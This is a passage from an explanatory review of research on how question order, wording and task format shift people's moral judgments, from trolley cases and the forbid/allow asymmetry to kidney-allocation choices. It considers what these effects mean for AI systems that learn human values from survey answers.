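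The theory's prediction that ratings of Push will not change at all is harder to support, because small experiments easily miss small effects. In the experiment with different numbers of lives, Push received slightly higher ratings after Switch in both versions (*d* of about 0.17 in each). Neither difference was statistically significant, but an experiment would need about 540 people in each order to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. A much larger experiment, described below, found almost exactly the same effect size for Push.

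### Teacups, a used car and the courts

Mihailov and colleagues tested whether the order effect would survive with a case meant to arouse less emotion. They first replicated the usual pattern with 162 people. Ratings of Switch were lower after Push (*d* = 0.60), and ratings of Push did not change significantly. They then replaced Push with a trapdoor case like Drop. People still distinguished less sharply between the two cases when the trapdoor case came first, but the effect was small, and ratings of each case on its own did not change significantly. Mihailov and colleagues count this against the emotion theory. But dropping someone to their death presumably still arouses some aversion, and an emotion theorist would expect less aversion to produce a smaller effect.

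Their next experiments involved teacups. In one case, someone can save five cups by diverting a toy train towards a sixth. In the other, the only way to save the five is to throw a cup at a toy truck. Here order affected both verdicts. Diverting the train seemed less acceptable after the throwing case (*d* = 0.45), and throwing a cup seemed more acceptable after the diverting case (*d* = 0.27). The emotion theory predicts no effect with teacups, and the attention theory predicts an effect on only one case. Mihailov and colleagues call the result a puzzle and suggest that the first verdict may act as an anchor, a starting point from which people don't adjust far enough.

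When participants judged whether the person had broken a household rule against breaking teacups, the order of the cases made no detectable difference. When the victims were human and the rule was against killing, Switch seemed more of a violation to participants if it came after Push, but the result was only borderline significant. The effect of order may therefore depend on the question as well as the cases.

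Order effects also occur in cases that aren't life-or-death. Demaree-Cotton describes an experiment by Haidt and Baron (1996) about a man who lies to sell a defective car. Participants judged him when the buyer was a stranger, an acquaintance and a friend. When the stranger came first, 88% rated lying to the friend as worse than lying to the stranger, compared with 66% when the friend came first. By Demaree-Cotton's method, at least 22% of people would have compared the two lies differently if they had seen the cases in the other order.

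In all of these experiments except the one with PosPush, the verdict that changed moved towards the earlier one. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) reports that a verdict can also move away from the earlier one. In five studies with 1,023 participants, nearly all of them laypeople, each person decided two similar legal cases, one that people tend to view favourably and one that they tend to view unfavourably. One pair concerned whether a patient who wished to die could lawfully end his life in a hospital so that others could receive his organs. The patient had multiple sclerosis in one case and depression in the other.

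In each pair, the verdict on one case depended on the order and the verdict on the other stayed stable, as with Switch and Push. In some pairs, however, the unstable verdict became less like the preceding one, which a wish for consistency can't explain. This might happen because the first case makes people notice something that the second one lacks, but the researchers failed to produce the same shift when they made the relevant information more prominent by other means. So a learner that assumed each answer was pulled towards the previous one would sometimes correct in the wrong direction.

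### Philosophers and other academics

Most participants in these experiments had probably never thought about such cases before. People who have studied them for years might hold steadier views, which matters to anyone who hopes to learn values from a few experts instead of many novices.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) compared professional philosophers with other academics and with people outside universities. Besides trolley cases, they used cases about moral luck, such as whether a drunk driver deserves more blame if someone happens to die. They also used cases about doing and allowing harm, such as whether snatching a life preserver from a drowning person is worse than failing to offer one's own. The order effects were similar in size in all three groups.

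Schwitzgebel and Cushman designed their 2015 study to give expertise a better chance of protecting against order effects. They emailed academics in the United States and received answers from 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each person judged Switch and either Push or Drop, in random order, on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

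| Case | Average badness when first | Average badness when second | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |

The midpoint of the scale is 4, so on average people called diverting the trolley mildly good when they judged it first and mildly bad when they judged it second. They judged Push and Drop slightly less bad after Switch. With about 700 people for each of those two cases, the study could detect shifts that smaller studies had missed. The asymmetry is therefore real, but it is a difference in the size of the shift. All three verdicts moved towards the one before, as we would expect if people want to be consistent.

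The order also changed how many people saw a moral difference between the cases. When Switch came first, 24% gave Push and Switch the same rating, compared with 45% when Push came first. For Drop and Switch, the figures were 46% and 70%. The effect was no smaller when a lever replaced bare hands, which is further evidence against the emotion theory.

Drop and Switch differ mainly in whether the death is a means or a side effect. A value learner that used these ratings to estimate how many people care about that distinction would get 54% from respondents who saw Switch first and 30% from those who saw Drop first.

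Participants then answered two disease-type questions, one in each wording. On the first question they answered, 32% of philosophers chose the risky programme when the wording described lives saved and 79% when it described deaths. The figures for other academics were 43% and 83%. The philosophers' shift is about 2.1 on the log-odds scale, compared with 1.24 in the pandemic survey.

The second answers showed an order effect. People were less inclined to gamble in the version about deaths if they had read the version about lives saved first, and more inclined to gamble in the version about lives saved if they had read the one about deaths first. The earlier question partly cancelled the effect of the later one's wording. Comparing each person's two answers would therefore underestimate how strongly the wording affects someone who reads only one version.

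### Reflection, familiarity and claimed expertise

Half of the participants in the 2015 study were asked to reflect. They had to wait at least 15 seconds before each question, and were told to consider arguments on both sides and how they might respond if someone described the case differently. They took about twice as long over the trolley cases as the other participants did. They also judged Push and Drop more harshly and were less likely to rate them the same as Switch, but reflection did not reduce the effect of order or of loss and gain wording.

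Among the philosophers, 77% said they were familiar with trolley problems and the Doctrine of the Double Effect, 40% said they already had a stable opinion about them, and 20% claimed expertise. None of these groups showed smaller order effects than other philosophers. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, the proportion who rated the two trolley cases alike was 26% when Switch came first and 56% when it came second, compared with 42% and 52% among the remaining philosophers.

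This doesn't establish that specialists are more suggestible, because there were only 99 of them, the difference between the groups was not quite significant, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman made many such comparisons. Their evidence on philosophers in general was better, with enough participants to detect a fairly small difference from other academics. The philosophers showed a slightly smaller order effect on the trolley pairs and a slightly larger framing effect on the disease-type questions, but chance could explain both differences.

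A 2012 finding that the order of cases affected which principles philosophers endorsed did not replicate in 2015. In the 2012 study, participants judged the trolley cases and then said whether they accepted the Doctrine of the Double Effect, which counts Push as worse than Switch. Among philosophers, 62% of those who saw Switch before Push endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. Philosophers seemed to have adopted whichever principle justified the verdicts they had just given. In 2015, the figures were 59% with Switch first and 62% with Push or Drop first, a small difference in the opposite direction.

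The 2015 result is precise enough to make a 16-point effect unlikely under that study's conditions. But the study differed from the earlier one in several ways, including the disease-type questions that came before the principles. Only 66 philosophers both took a version close to the original and did not know of the earlier research, far too few to tell whether the original effect replicates.

The cases people saw did have some effect on the principles they accepted. Non-philosophers endorsed the Doctrine of the Double Effect more often if they had judged Push (60%) than if they had judged Drop (50%), although the doctrine treats the two alike. Philosophers showed a similar but non-significant difference. So asking about general principles instead of cases might avoid some order effects, but the answers may still depend on the rest of the questionnaire.

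### The dispute over expertise

The philosopher Regina Rini found the 2012 result puzzling because someone who has taught a problem for decades should remember their answer, whatever the order of the questions. Rini suggested that the philosophers who shifted may never have formed a view on these cases, or may have known that their reactions varied. If so, they would be unlikely to base a theory on those reactions, and the experiment would provide little evidence about philosophers who do base theories on theirs.

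Schwitzgebel and Cushman included the questions about familiarity and stable opinions in their 2015 study partly in response to this. People who claimed a stable opinion shifted as much as the rest, so Schwitzgebel argues that philosophers seem to have little idea how stable their own opinions are. Rini replied that it is embarrassing to call one's professional opinions unstable, so a simple question may not identify the people whose opinions are stable. A better test would select philosophers who rely on these intuitions in their published work. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that the best-known writers on trolley problems would change their verdicts with the order of the cases, but nobody has tested this.

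Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood object that perception also shows order effects, yet nobody concludes from this that perception is unreliable. Schwitzgebel agrees that the mere existence of an effect proves little and that its size and range are what matter. He puts the typical shift in his experiments at 10 to 20 percentage points. Horne and Livengood also argue that people may learn something from the first case, which would make some of the shift reasonable.

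They add that a brief questionnaire is unlikely to change a philosopher's views for long. Schwitzgebel accepts this too, but thinks it misses the worry that the same person might be swayed one way on one occasion and the other way on the next. Even a temporary influence can cause trouble for a value learner, because it has only the answer given at the time.

Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later extended the comparison to other effects. They gave moral philosophers and laypeople five scenarios, each designed to produce a different framing effect. Taken together, the framings shifted the verdicts of both groups. The average shift was somewhat larger among laypeople, but the difference was not statistically significant. The disease-type scenario produced the largest effect and was the only one that clearly affected the philosophers.

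In another scenario, a man can make a noise that draws a shark away from five swimmers and towards a fisherman. Laypeople agreed more with making the noise when the question mentioned the five being saved than when it mentioned the fisherman being killed. The wording had no significant effect on the philosophers. Horvath and Wiegmann see this as a genuine advantage for the philosophers, but an effect that is significant in one group and not in the other doesn't prove that the groups differ. They acknowledge that the difference would not be significant after a correction for testing several scenarios.

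One of the other scenarios tested whether people judge their own actions differently from someone else's. An earlier experiment had found that both philosophers and laypeople do, but Horvath and Wiegmann found no effect in either group. They hold that philosophers may have an advantage with some kinds of presentation, and that only experiments can show which ones. A designer who gave experts' verdicts extra weight would need evidence of such an advantage for each kind of question. For trolley pairs and disease-type problems, existing evidence gives no reason to expect philosophers' verdicts to depend less on presentation than anyone else's.

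## Group experiments on the wording and form of the question

Psychologists often compare answers about whether an act is wrong, forbidden, inappropriate or blameworthy as if these words were synonyms. If they are, any regular difference between the answers is a wording effect; otherwise, the difference may simply reflect what the words mean, in which case whoever pools the answers is making the mistake.

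### Four adjectives and "morally"

O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, gave 740 American adults 15 short stories about morally questionable acts. The stories included Switch, Push and a third trolley case, along with others about incest, cannibalism, lying, drunk driving, keeping the money from a lost wallet and messily eating strange food. After each story, participants rated a statement such as "turning the train was wrong" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree). Each participant saw only one of four adjectives across all the stories, and half of the participants saw "morally" before it.

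| Adjective | All 15 stories | Sexual and other taboos with no victim | Disgusting eating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 5.81 | 6.17 | 4.00 |
| Inappropriate | 5.80 | 6.31 | 4.10 |
| Forbidden | 5.59 | 6.17 | 3.41 |
| Blameworthy | 5.45 | 5.60 | 3.42 |

The largest gap across all the stories, between "wrong" and "blameworthy", was 0.36 points. Ratings of a single story typically had a standard deviation of more than two points, so the gap corresponds to a *d* of roughly 0.15. Wording had no detectable effect on ratings of the stories about deceit, drunk driving, the lost wallet or sex in public.

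Adding "morally" lowered the average rating from 5.76 to 5.57. Only the eating stories showed a clear effect, with a fall from 4.09 to 3.37. O'Hara and colleagues call the influence of wording negligible, partly because the averages stayed on the same side of the scale's midpoint, 5. That is true of the two eating stories taken together, but the average for eating disgustingly in public fell from 5.52 to 4.44, crossing from the side that condemns the act to the side that accepts it. People were probably answering a different question in each version, because bad table manners can be wrong in the sense of rude, and "morally" rules that sense out.

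O'Hara and colleagues also varied the order of the stories within each type, so the effects of order and wording can be compared directly. The average for the three trolley cases was 3.73 when Switch came first and 4.90 when it came last. That 1.17-point gap is more than three times the gap between "wrong" and "blameworthy". In the trolley cases alone, the four adjectives did not differ significantly overall. Averaging the published figures gives about 4.5 for "wrong" and 4.0 for "blameworthy", so the difference may be real there too, but it would be about half as large as the effect of order.

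The two averages for order are also both below the midpoint of 5, so dismissing shifts that don't cross the midpoint would mean dismissing this order effect too. Both shifts would affect a learner that uses the ratings themselves and not just which side of the midpoint they fall on.

O'Hara and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment could have hidden some differences between wordings. Each participant judged very different stories one after another, always with the same phrase and with the types of story in a fixed order.

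### Questions that differ in meaning

Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2017), in *It's not right but it's permitted*, asked 660 participants to judge dilemmas in which someone commits a smaller wrong to prevent a greater harm. Participants answered six questions about each dilemma, so they could compare the terms directly. They judged the act more harshly when asked whether the person *should* do it, or whether it was the *best* action, than when asked whether it was wrong, blameworthy, impermissible or unacceptable.

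Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal suggest that people want to avoid looking callous. A simpler explanation is that some respondents may think a bystander is free either to sacrifice one person for five or to refuse. They can then deny both that the bystander should act and that acting is wrong, without inconsistency.

The experiment also varied what the story said about the law. On a seven-point scale of condemnation, the average was 3.35 when the act was legal, 3.90 when the story did not mention the law and 4.37 when the act carried a four-year prison sentence. Legal status explained about 3% of the variation in answers about impermissibility and less than 2% for every other term, so some people may read "impermissible" as partly a question about rules. The difference between terms did not hold up in a second analysis that compared dilemmas instead of people, so it needs confirmation.

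In *Within your rights*, Murray, Jiménez-Leal and Amaya argue that earlier researchers found little difference between "wrong" and "impermissible" because they used unsuitable cases. Few people think that anyone has a right to push a stranger in front of a trolley. Murray and colleagues instead chose selfish acts that people are entitled to do, such as refusing to change seats on a plane so that newlyweds can sit together, or mowing the lawn early on a Sunday while the neighbours sleep. On average, participants judged these acts bad but permissible, rating them about 36 for goodness and 62 for permissibility on scales from 0 to 100.

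Later experiments in the series, which had 1,438 participants in total, found a reason for the split. Beliefs about a person's rights predicted ratings of permissibility, while beliefs about character predicted ratings of wrongness. A designer who corrected for the split as a bias would remove information about what people think others are entitled to do.

### Forbidding and not allowing

Other pairs of questions seem to differ only in wording. In 1941 the pollster Donald Rugg reported an experiment on public speeches against democracy. When asked whether the United States should forbid such speeches, 54% of respondents said yes, but when asked whether it should allow them, 75% said no. Opposition differed by 21 percentage points, or about 0.9 on the log-odds scale, even though not allowing a speech seems to be the same as forbidding it. This difference is somewhat smaller than the shift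 in the disease problem during the pandemic.

Holleman (1999), in *Wording Effects in Survey Research Using Meta-Analysis to Explain the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*, combined all the experiments since 1940 that compared "forbid" with "allow". On average, people were considerably more likely to answer "no, not forbid" than "yes, allow", but the size of the effect varied greatly. Most of the questions were political. Chessa and Holleman (2007), in *Answering attitudinal questions*, used both verbs in a questionnaire about medical and ethical issues and describe the same tendency to say "no" to both forms. Researchers have since found a tendency to answer "no" in some language models' responses to moral dilemmas.

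A tendency to answer "no" makes respondents look more permissive to a learner if the question is about forbidding and more restrictive if it is about allowing. A designer who used only one of the verbs would get a consistent picture of the respondents' values, with no sign that it was biased.

Researchers disagree about why "forbid" and "allow" questions get different answers. *Not forbidding isn't allowing*, which reports four experiments with 1,008 German adults, attributes the difference to people who don't care about the issue and reject both proposals because they want neither to forbid the thing nor to endorse it. On this view the two questions differ slightly in meaning, because to "allow" something can suggest approving of it. *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* proposes instead that people hold the same attitude but translate it differently into an answer. "Forbid" sounds extreme, so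 people need to be more strongly opposed to say yes to forbidding something than to say no to allowing it. If this is right, both questions measure the attitude equally well and only the cut-off between "yes" and "no" moves, which is the kind of shift that a frame offset can represent.

The choice of verb may also affect how people respond to later information. In the three experiments of *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion*, 655 participants read arguments on both sides of issues such as euthanasia. Their attitudes changed more when the question was about forbidding than when it was about allowing. Applying an offset to the answer would not undo a change in the attitude itself.

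The largest test took place before the 2014 city elections in Utrecht. Holleman, Kamoen and colleagues (2016), in *Positive vs. Negative*, changed the wording of statements on a website that compares voters' opinions with party programmes. Their analysis covers 31,112 users. For example, some users read that the city should allow the most polluting cars in the centre, while others read that it should ban them. On a five-point scale, negative verbs such as "ban" raised the average favourability of the answers from 3.03 to 3.08. Holleman and colleagues report a *d* of 0.13, dividing the difference by the spread between questions. Dividing by the spread of individual answers, as is usual, gives about 0.04.

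The effect varies widely around this average. Holleman and colleagues estimate that for 80% of such questions it lies between −0.59 and +0.69 points, so the usual direction does not reliably predict the effect for a particular question. They suggest that a harsh verb may matter less when its object, such as a polluting car, is already unpopular. The average effect was about six times as large among the least politically sophisticated users as among the most sophisticated, as measured by education and interest in politics. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no comparable reduction in order and framing effects among philosophers.

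### Ranking the same acts in different ways

Questionnaires can also differ in the task they set. To find out which of two acts people think is better, a researcher can ask them to rate each act alone, rate the two side by side, or choose between them. The researcher can also use matching, in which people fill in a missing number to make the two acts equally good. Decision theorists hold that equivalent methods should all give the same ranking, a principle called procedure invariance.

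Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024), in *Moral preference reversals*, tested this principle in six studies with 719 participants. A conference poster on the same research, *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas* (2023), gives many of the figures. Participants compared two kinds of killing. In one, a person kills somebody directly, with shocking violence, to save 100 others. In the other, the killing is indirect, through a mechanism, and saves five.

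When people saw only one kind of killing, they rated the indirect kind as more right (1.32) than the direct kind (0.13). When they saw both on the same page, they rated the indirect killing 0.50 and the direct one 0.59. Landy and colleagues call this a reversal, and their test shows that the gap between the two acts changed. But a difference of 0.09 is tiny. In this sample, the preference for indirect killing disappeared, and there is little sign of a preference for direct killing. Most of the change came from the milder, indirect act, which people rated lower when they saw it beside the more violent one, much as they rate Switch lower after Push.

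The matching task produced larger differences. Suppose someone writes that directly killing one person would have to save 40 others to be as right as indirectly killing one to save five. A direct killing that saves 100 more than meets that requirement, so the answer counts as a preference for that option. The table shows how often people favoured the direct killing.

| Participants | Choice or rating | Matching |
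|---|---|---|
| 97 people, choice against matching | 60% | 92% |
| 93 people, rating against matching | 53% | 93% |
| 134 students, who did both about two weeks apart | 53% | 86% |

Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, attribute such results to attention. Filling in a number makes people weigh one quantity against another, while choosing and rating leave more room for a vivid feature such as violence or pain. Seeing two options side by side also makes quantities easier to judge, because it is hard to say whether saving five people is a lot without a comparison. Similarly, in *Principled moral sentiment and the flexibility of moral judgment and decision making*, people who evaluated two choices together responded to the total harm and ignored the difference between doing harm and allowing it.

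The matching results have a weakness, however, because a respondent who just copies the visible number will always appear to favour the direct killing. If the page shows that the indirect killing saves five, copying implies that the direct killing would need to save only five to match it, and it saves 100. If the page shows that the direct killing saves 100, copying implies that the indirect killing would need to save 100 to match it, and it saves only five. Some people may copy because they believe that only numbers matter, but others may do it to finish quickly. The task also assumes that some number of lives would make the acts equal, which a person with an absolute objection to violent killing does not accept.

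Lemli and Landy found the same pattern in a more ordinary setting. Participants compared pairs of cancer treatments in which one saved more patients and the other spared them a symptom such as chronic depression or chest pain. In a study of about 150 people, participants favoured the more effective treatment 85% of the time in matching and 60% in choice or rating, and the rate was higher in matching for all nine pairs. In another study, people who rated the treatments side by side preferred the more effective one, while people who rated them one at a time had no preference. But the main analysis of that study excluded the half of participants who failed a comprehension check.

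Changing the moral term does not remove the effect. In *Forbidden, Permissible, or Required?* (Hamblen, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024), 115 people compared the same two kinds of killing, and the task changed the ranking whether the term was "forbidden", "permissible" or "required".

### The Moral Machine and the missing option

The available options can also affect people's answers, as a dispute over self-driving cars shows. The Moral Machine, an online survey, collected about 40 million decisions from more than two million people. Each decision was a choice between two accidents, such as one that would kill an old man and one that would kill a young woman. The results suggested that people want cars to favour the young over the old, women over men, and people of high status over people of low status.

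In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) objected that the survey gave people no way to say that such features should not count. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how to program the cars. Among participants who had to choose, 87.7% preferred to save women over men, but when another group could also choose to treat men and women equally, 97.9% did so.

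One set of values can fit both groups' answers, so we need not assume that the format changed anyone's judgment. Under the Boltzmann-rational likelihood with β at 1, the forced choice implies that saving women is worth about 2.0 more than saving men. If the few people in the other group who rejected equality split between women and men in the same proportion, equal treatment is worth about 4.0 more than saving women. But a learner trained only on forced choices could rank the two bad options correctly and have no information about the option that nearly everyone prefers.

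Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), who had run the Moral Machine, replied that Bigman and Gray's third option had an unfair advantage because the other two mentioned killing and it mentioned only treating lives equally. They argued that the same policy would sound much worse if it were described as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had tried to address this in a second study, where the third option was to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Equality still received 92.6% for gender, but Awad and colleagues point out that its share fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. On lawfulness, the most popular answer changed to sparing people who obeyed the law, which 53.1% chose. The two studies recruited participants in different ways, so the wording may not explain the whole drop.

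Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from 585,531 users who set sliders to show how much each feature should matter, with equality in the middle. Most users still favoured younger people and those crossing legally. The most common setting for gender and fitness was equality. Social status was the only feature where the slider settings clearly differed from the original choices. Users had favoured people of high status in the scenarios but then asked for equal treatment. However, each slider started at an estimate of the user's preference based on those earlier choices, which may have kept some answers close to that estimate.

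Both sides' data therefore support equality for gender, fitness and status, but whether they support it for age depends on the method. "Equality" also needs a definition. In three experiments, Matros, Bilen and Matros (2026) found strong support for a rule that gives passengers and pedestrians a 50:50 chance of survival, even when there was one person on one side and many on the other. But Bigman and Gray's participants mostly wanted cars to save the larger number.

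### How predictable the changes are

Replacing one term of moral criticism with another usually shifts ratings only slightly, often because the terms mean different things. Switching between "forbid" and "allow" shifts answers in a consistent direction on average, but the Utrecht voters show that this average is a poor guide to a new question. Matching tasks have so far shifted answers by a lot, and in the same direction every time. The change from 60% to 92% is about 2.0 in log-odds, larger than the wording effect in the pandemic survey.

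There is much less evidence for that shift, however. Almost all of it comes from one research group, many of the comparisons involved about a hundred people, and nobody has repeated the experiments in dozens of laboratories as Klein and colleagues did with the disease problem. Three sets of experiments in Hao and Lewis's *Ethical choice reversals*, in which the context of an ethical choice reversed people's preferences, give some independent support for the broader idea. The evidence for order effects is stronger, since Schwitzgebel and Cushman had about 1,400 respondents and several earlier studies agreed with theirs. A designer has good grounds for including a frame offset for the disease problem or for Switch after Push, but would have to estimate the effect of a new question's wording from scratch.

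Lemli and Landy also tested the same people twice, so they could count reversals in both directions. They gave the cancer treatments to 138 students in two sessions at least 13 days apart, with a matching task in one session and choice or rating in the other. Averaged over the nine pairs of treatments, 29% of the students reversed their preference in the predicted direction and 17% reversed it in the opposite direction. A comparison between groups would have shown only the net difference of about 12 points, although nearly half of the answers changed.

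## Repeated measurements of the same people

Lemli and Landy tested each student twice, so they could count the students who moved against the trend. Experiments that compare groups can only set limits on how many people would have answered differently.

### How many people a frame could affect

In the original disease problem, 72% chose the sure programme in the gain version and 22% chose it in the loss version. If everyone had answered both versions, with no memory of the earlier one, some people would have chosen the same programme both times. Others would have moved with the frame, choosing the sure programme in the gain version and the gamble in the loss version, and some might have done the reverse. In every 100 people, those who moved with the frame would have to outnumber those who moved against it by 50, because 72 − 22 = 50.

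So at least 50% of people would change their answers, and exactly 50% if nobody moved against the frame. The upper limit is reached when as many people as possible move against it. Anyone who does so chooses the sure programme in the loss version, and only 22% of people choose that. If all 22% move against the frame, then 72% move with it, so 94% change their answers and the remaining 6% gamble both times.

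The same reasoning works for any two percentages *p* and *q*. The share of people who would change is at least the difference between them and at most the smaller of *p* + *q* and 200 − *p* − *q*.

A figure near 94% is hard to believe, since almost nobody would then prefer the sure programme under both wordings. But the limits are also wide when two groups give nearly the same answers. Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello found that 46% of people accepted pushing in one order of cases and 48% in the other. Anything from 2% to 94% of individuals could have changed their verdicts, provided about as many moved one way as the other.

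### The estimate that 80% of intuitions are unaffected

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a philosopher who later co-wrote several of the studies described below, argued that framing effects make moral intuitions too unreliable to trust without independent support. In reply, Demaree-Cotton collected 30 statistically significant effects on moral judgments, most of them order effects. The two groups' percentages differed by 20 points on average, so she concluded that about 80% of judgments would have been the same under the other frame. Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested that a 45% chance of error is too high for a belief to be justified. Demaree-Cotton thought 80% reliability was probably enough for at least provisional trust.

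Her 20% is the lower limit on how many judgments would change. The upper limit, averaged over the same 30 pairs of percentages, is 69%. Her data are therefore compatible with 31% to 80% of judgments staying the same, and she chose the most favourable figure, 80%. As she states in an aside, that figure is correct only if nobody moves against the frame, which would be true if frames pushed everyone in the same direction and nobody ever wavered.

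McDonald and colleagues correctly object that a difference between groups is not the chance that a randomly chosen person's judgment depends on the frame, and that it hides differences between people. Their claim that their meta-analysis shows moral intuitions to be less reliable than Demaree-Cotton suggests is harder to accept, because their average between-subjects effect corresponds to a split of about 61% to 39%, a gap of 22 points, almost the same as hers. Their within-subjects average, a *d* of 0.67, is more informative. If the changes in people's ratings follow a bell curve, it means that about 75% of people shift their ratings with the frame and 25% against it, though some of this movement would be random.

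Both sides also need to distinguish changed answers from wrong ones. Someone who calls an act right under one frame and wrong under the other is mistaken under only one of them. If the two frames are equally common, the error rate due to framing is half the rate of change, or about 10% at Demaree-Cotton's lower limit and 34% at the upper limit. Both figures are below Sinnott-Armstrong's 45%, but they exclude errors by people whose verdicts never change.

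Andow (2016), in *Reliable but not home free?*, argues that moral philosophy has a problem even if framing rarely changes which verdict people reach, because it may still change how strongly they hold it. When two intuitions conflict, a philosopher may keep the stronger one, so a frame that weakens an intuition could change the resulting theory. Strength also matters in the Boltzmann-rational likelihood. With β at 1, a fall in *v* from 2 to 1 lowers the chance of a favourable verdict from 88% to 73%. Most people would still give the same answer, but the learner's estimate of how much they care would halve.

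Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, tested four types of moral framing effect by showing both versions to the same people, because they too thought that comparing groups could not give an accurate estimate. They conclude that their results strengthen the case that some moral judgments are unreliable. Limiting the conclusion to some judgments seems right, since testing four types of effect can't establish a general rate of error.

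### Changes when nothing relevant has changed

Some people who answer differently under two frames would also have answered differently if they had read the same version twice. An experimenter who asks each person about each frame only once will count them as affected by the frame.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, measured this background variation. They asked 288 people, nearly all British, to judge six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. In each dilemma, someone could cause one death to save five people, and participants rated the act from 1 ("Definitely should do it") to 7 ("Definitely should not do it"). Each participant saw the dilemmas in the same order both times, so order can't explain the changes in their ratings. Only the characters' names differed between the two sessions, to make the dilemmas harder to recognise.

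On average, 49% of ratings changed, typically by about two points, and 14% crossed the scale's midpoint. The share that crossed ranged from 8% to 20% across dilemmas, and was 10% for the footbridge case, which corresponds to Push. Consistent with Andow's argument, someone who recorded only whether people were for or against the act would miss most of the changes.

If someone gives their usual answer with a fixed probability *p* and otherwise gives the other answer, two of their answers will differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is 14% when *p* is about 92%. In this case, a change rate of 14% means that about 8% of answers, not 14%, depart from the person's usual view.

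Demaree-Cotton had wondered whether her 20% meant that a fifth of people are always swayed by frames or that everyone is swayed a fifth of the time. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's data can answer the corresponding question about ordinary instability:

| Dilemmas on which a person crossed the midpoint | Observed share of people | Expected if every answer had a 14% chance of crossing |
|---|---|---|
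| None | 46% | 40% |
| One | 33% | 40% |
| Two | 16% | 16% |
| Three or more | 5% | 4% |

The two columns are close, so the changes don't come mainly from a small group of unreliable people. People may differ more in how much changes in presentation affect them. Landy and colleagues found that people who have more faith in their intuition differ from others in how readily their moral preferences reverse when the task changes.

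Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong then tested whether people had changed their minds for good reasons. They invited the same participants back for a third round, again about a week later, and 241 gave usable answers. If people had found better arguments, their new verdicts should have lasted, but those who had crossed the midpoint on a dilemma between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of crossing again before the third. Only 16% of participants reported changing their minds after thinking about or discussing a dilemma, and they accounted for less than a fifth of the crossings.

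We would expect this from random noise. Under the Boltzmann-rational likelihood, someone who finds a case nearly balanced will often switch sides, while someone with a clear view rarely will. People who have changed their answer once are therefore more likely to change it again. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also point out that some changes may be measurement error. People may answer a questionnaire about runaway trolleys less consistently than they would judge a real event.

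In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren found that responses to dilemmas and to the items of two general questionnaires about morality were similarly stable on three different measures. This suggests that dilemmas are a fair test of stability, even though they are designed to be hard.

In *Fallible but improvable* (2026), 1,313 people each judged five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale, and gave the two cases in a pair different ratings 62% of the time. Ordinary wavering could account for much of this, since Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's participants changed 49% of their ratings when the case was exactly the same. But the two studies used different cases and scales, so subtracting one figure from the other would not give a reliable estimate of the effect of presentation.

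Participants then judged all the cases again. In the group that again saw them one at a time, the gaps between paired ratings totaled an average of 5.11 points per person in the first round and 3.68 in the second. Noise alone would not have reduced this total, because some ratings that had matched by chance would have moved apart while others moved closer. The fall was larger, from 5.10 to 2.98, in a group that saw the two cases in each pair together. So people do try to treat like cases alike, and asking them again can change their answers as well as measure how stable those answers are.

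### Choosing between kidney patients

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, used a task closer to those used by designers of AI systems. Participants read descriptions of two patients and decided which should receive the only available kidney. They completed up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 comparisons in each. Six comparisons recurred in every session, and in the second study they appeared twice per session. The patients' left-right positions and the order of their listed features varied at random.

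One of the hard comparisons in the second study was between these patients:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 10 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 1 | 0 |
| Years already waiting | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly working hours afterwards | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | Underweight | Obese |

Participants chose Patient A 53% of the time, but on average each person gave his or her own more common answer 86% of the time. If everyone had tossed a coin for each of 20 answers, that second figure would have been about 59%. Most of the near-even split therefore came from steady disagreement between people, which group percentages can't distinguish from individual indecision.

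Boerstler and colleagues define instability as the share of answers that depart from a person's more common choice. They put the average for controversial comparisons at around 10–18%, although the four comparisons on which participants disagreed substantially fall between 10% and 14%. For the three easy comparisons in the second study, the average was 1% or less. These figures are not directly comparable with the 14% of ratings that crossed the midpoint in the dilemmas, because that figure measures how often two answers differ. On that measure, two answers by the same person to a hard kidney comparison would differ about one time in five.

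Only 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second gave enough answers to be analysed. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed at least three sessions, using eight features instead of four or five. Average instability ranged from 6% to 20%. It was lowest when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and higher when the advantages were evenly divided.

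### Why instability rises with difficulty

Both teams used the Bradley–Terry model to estimate how much weight each person gave to each feature. In this model, each patient's score is the sum of the weighted features, and the probability of choosing a patient depends on the difference between the two patients' scores. For two options, the model has the same form as the Boltzmann-rational likelihood. Among Boerstler and colleagues' hard comparisons, people's choices were less stable when their estimated scores for the two patients were closer (the correlation between stability and the difference in scores was 0.43).

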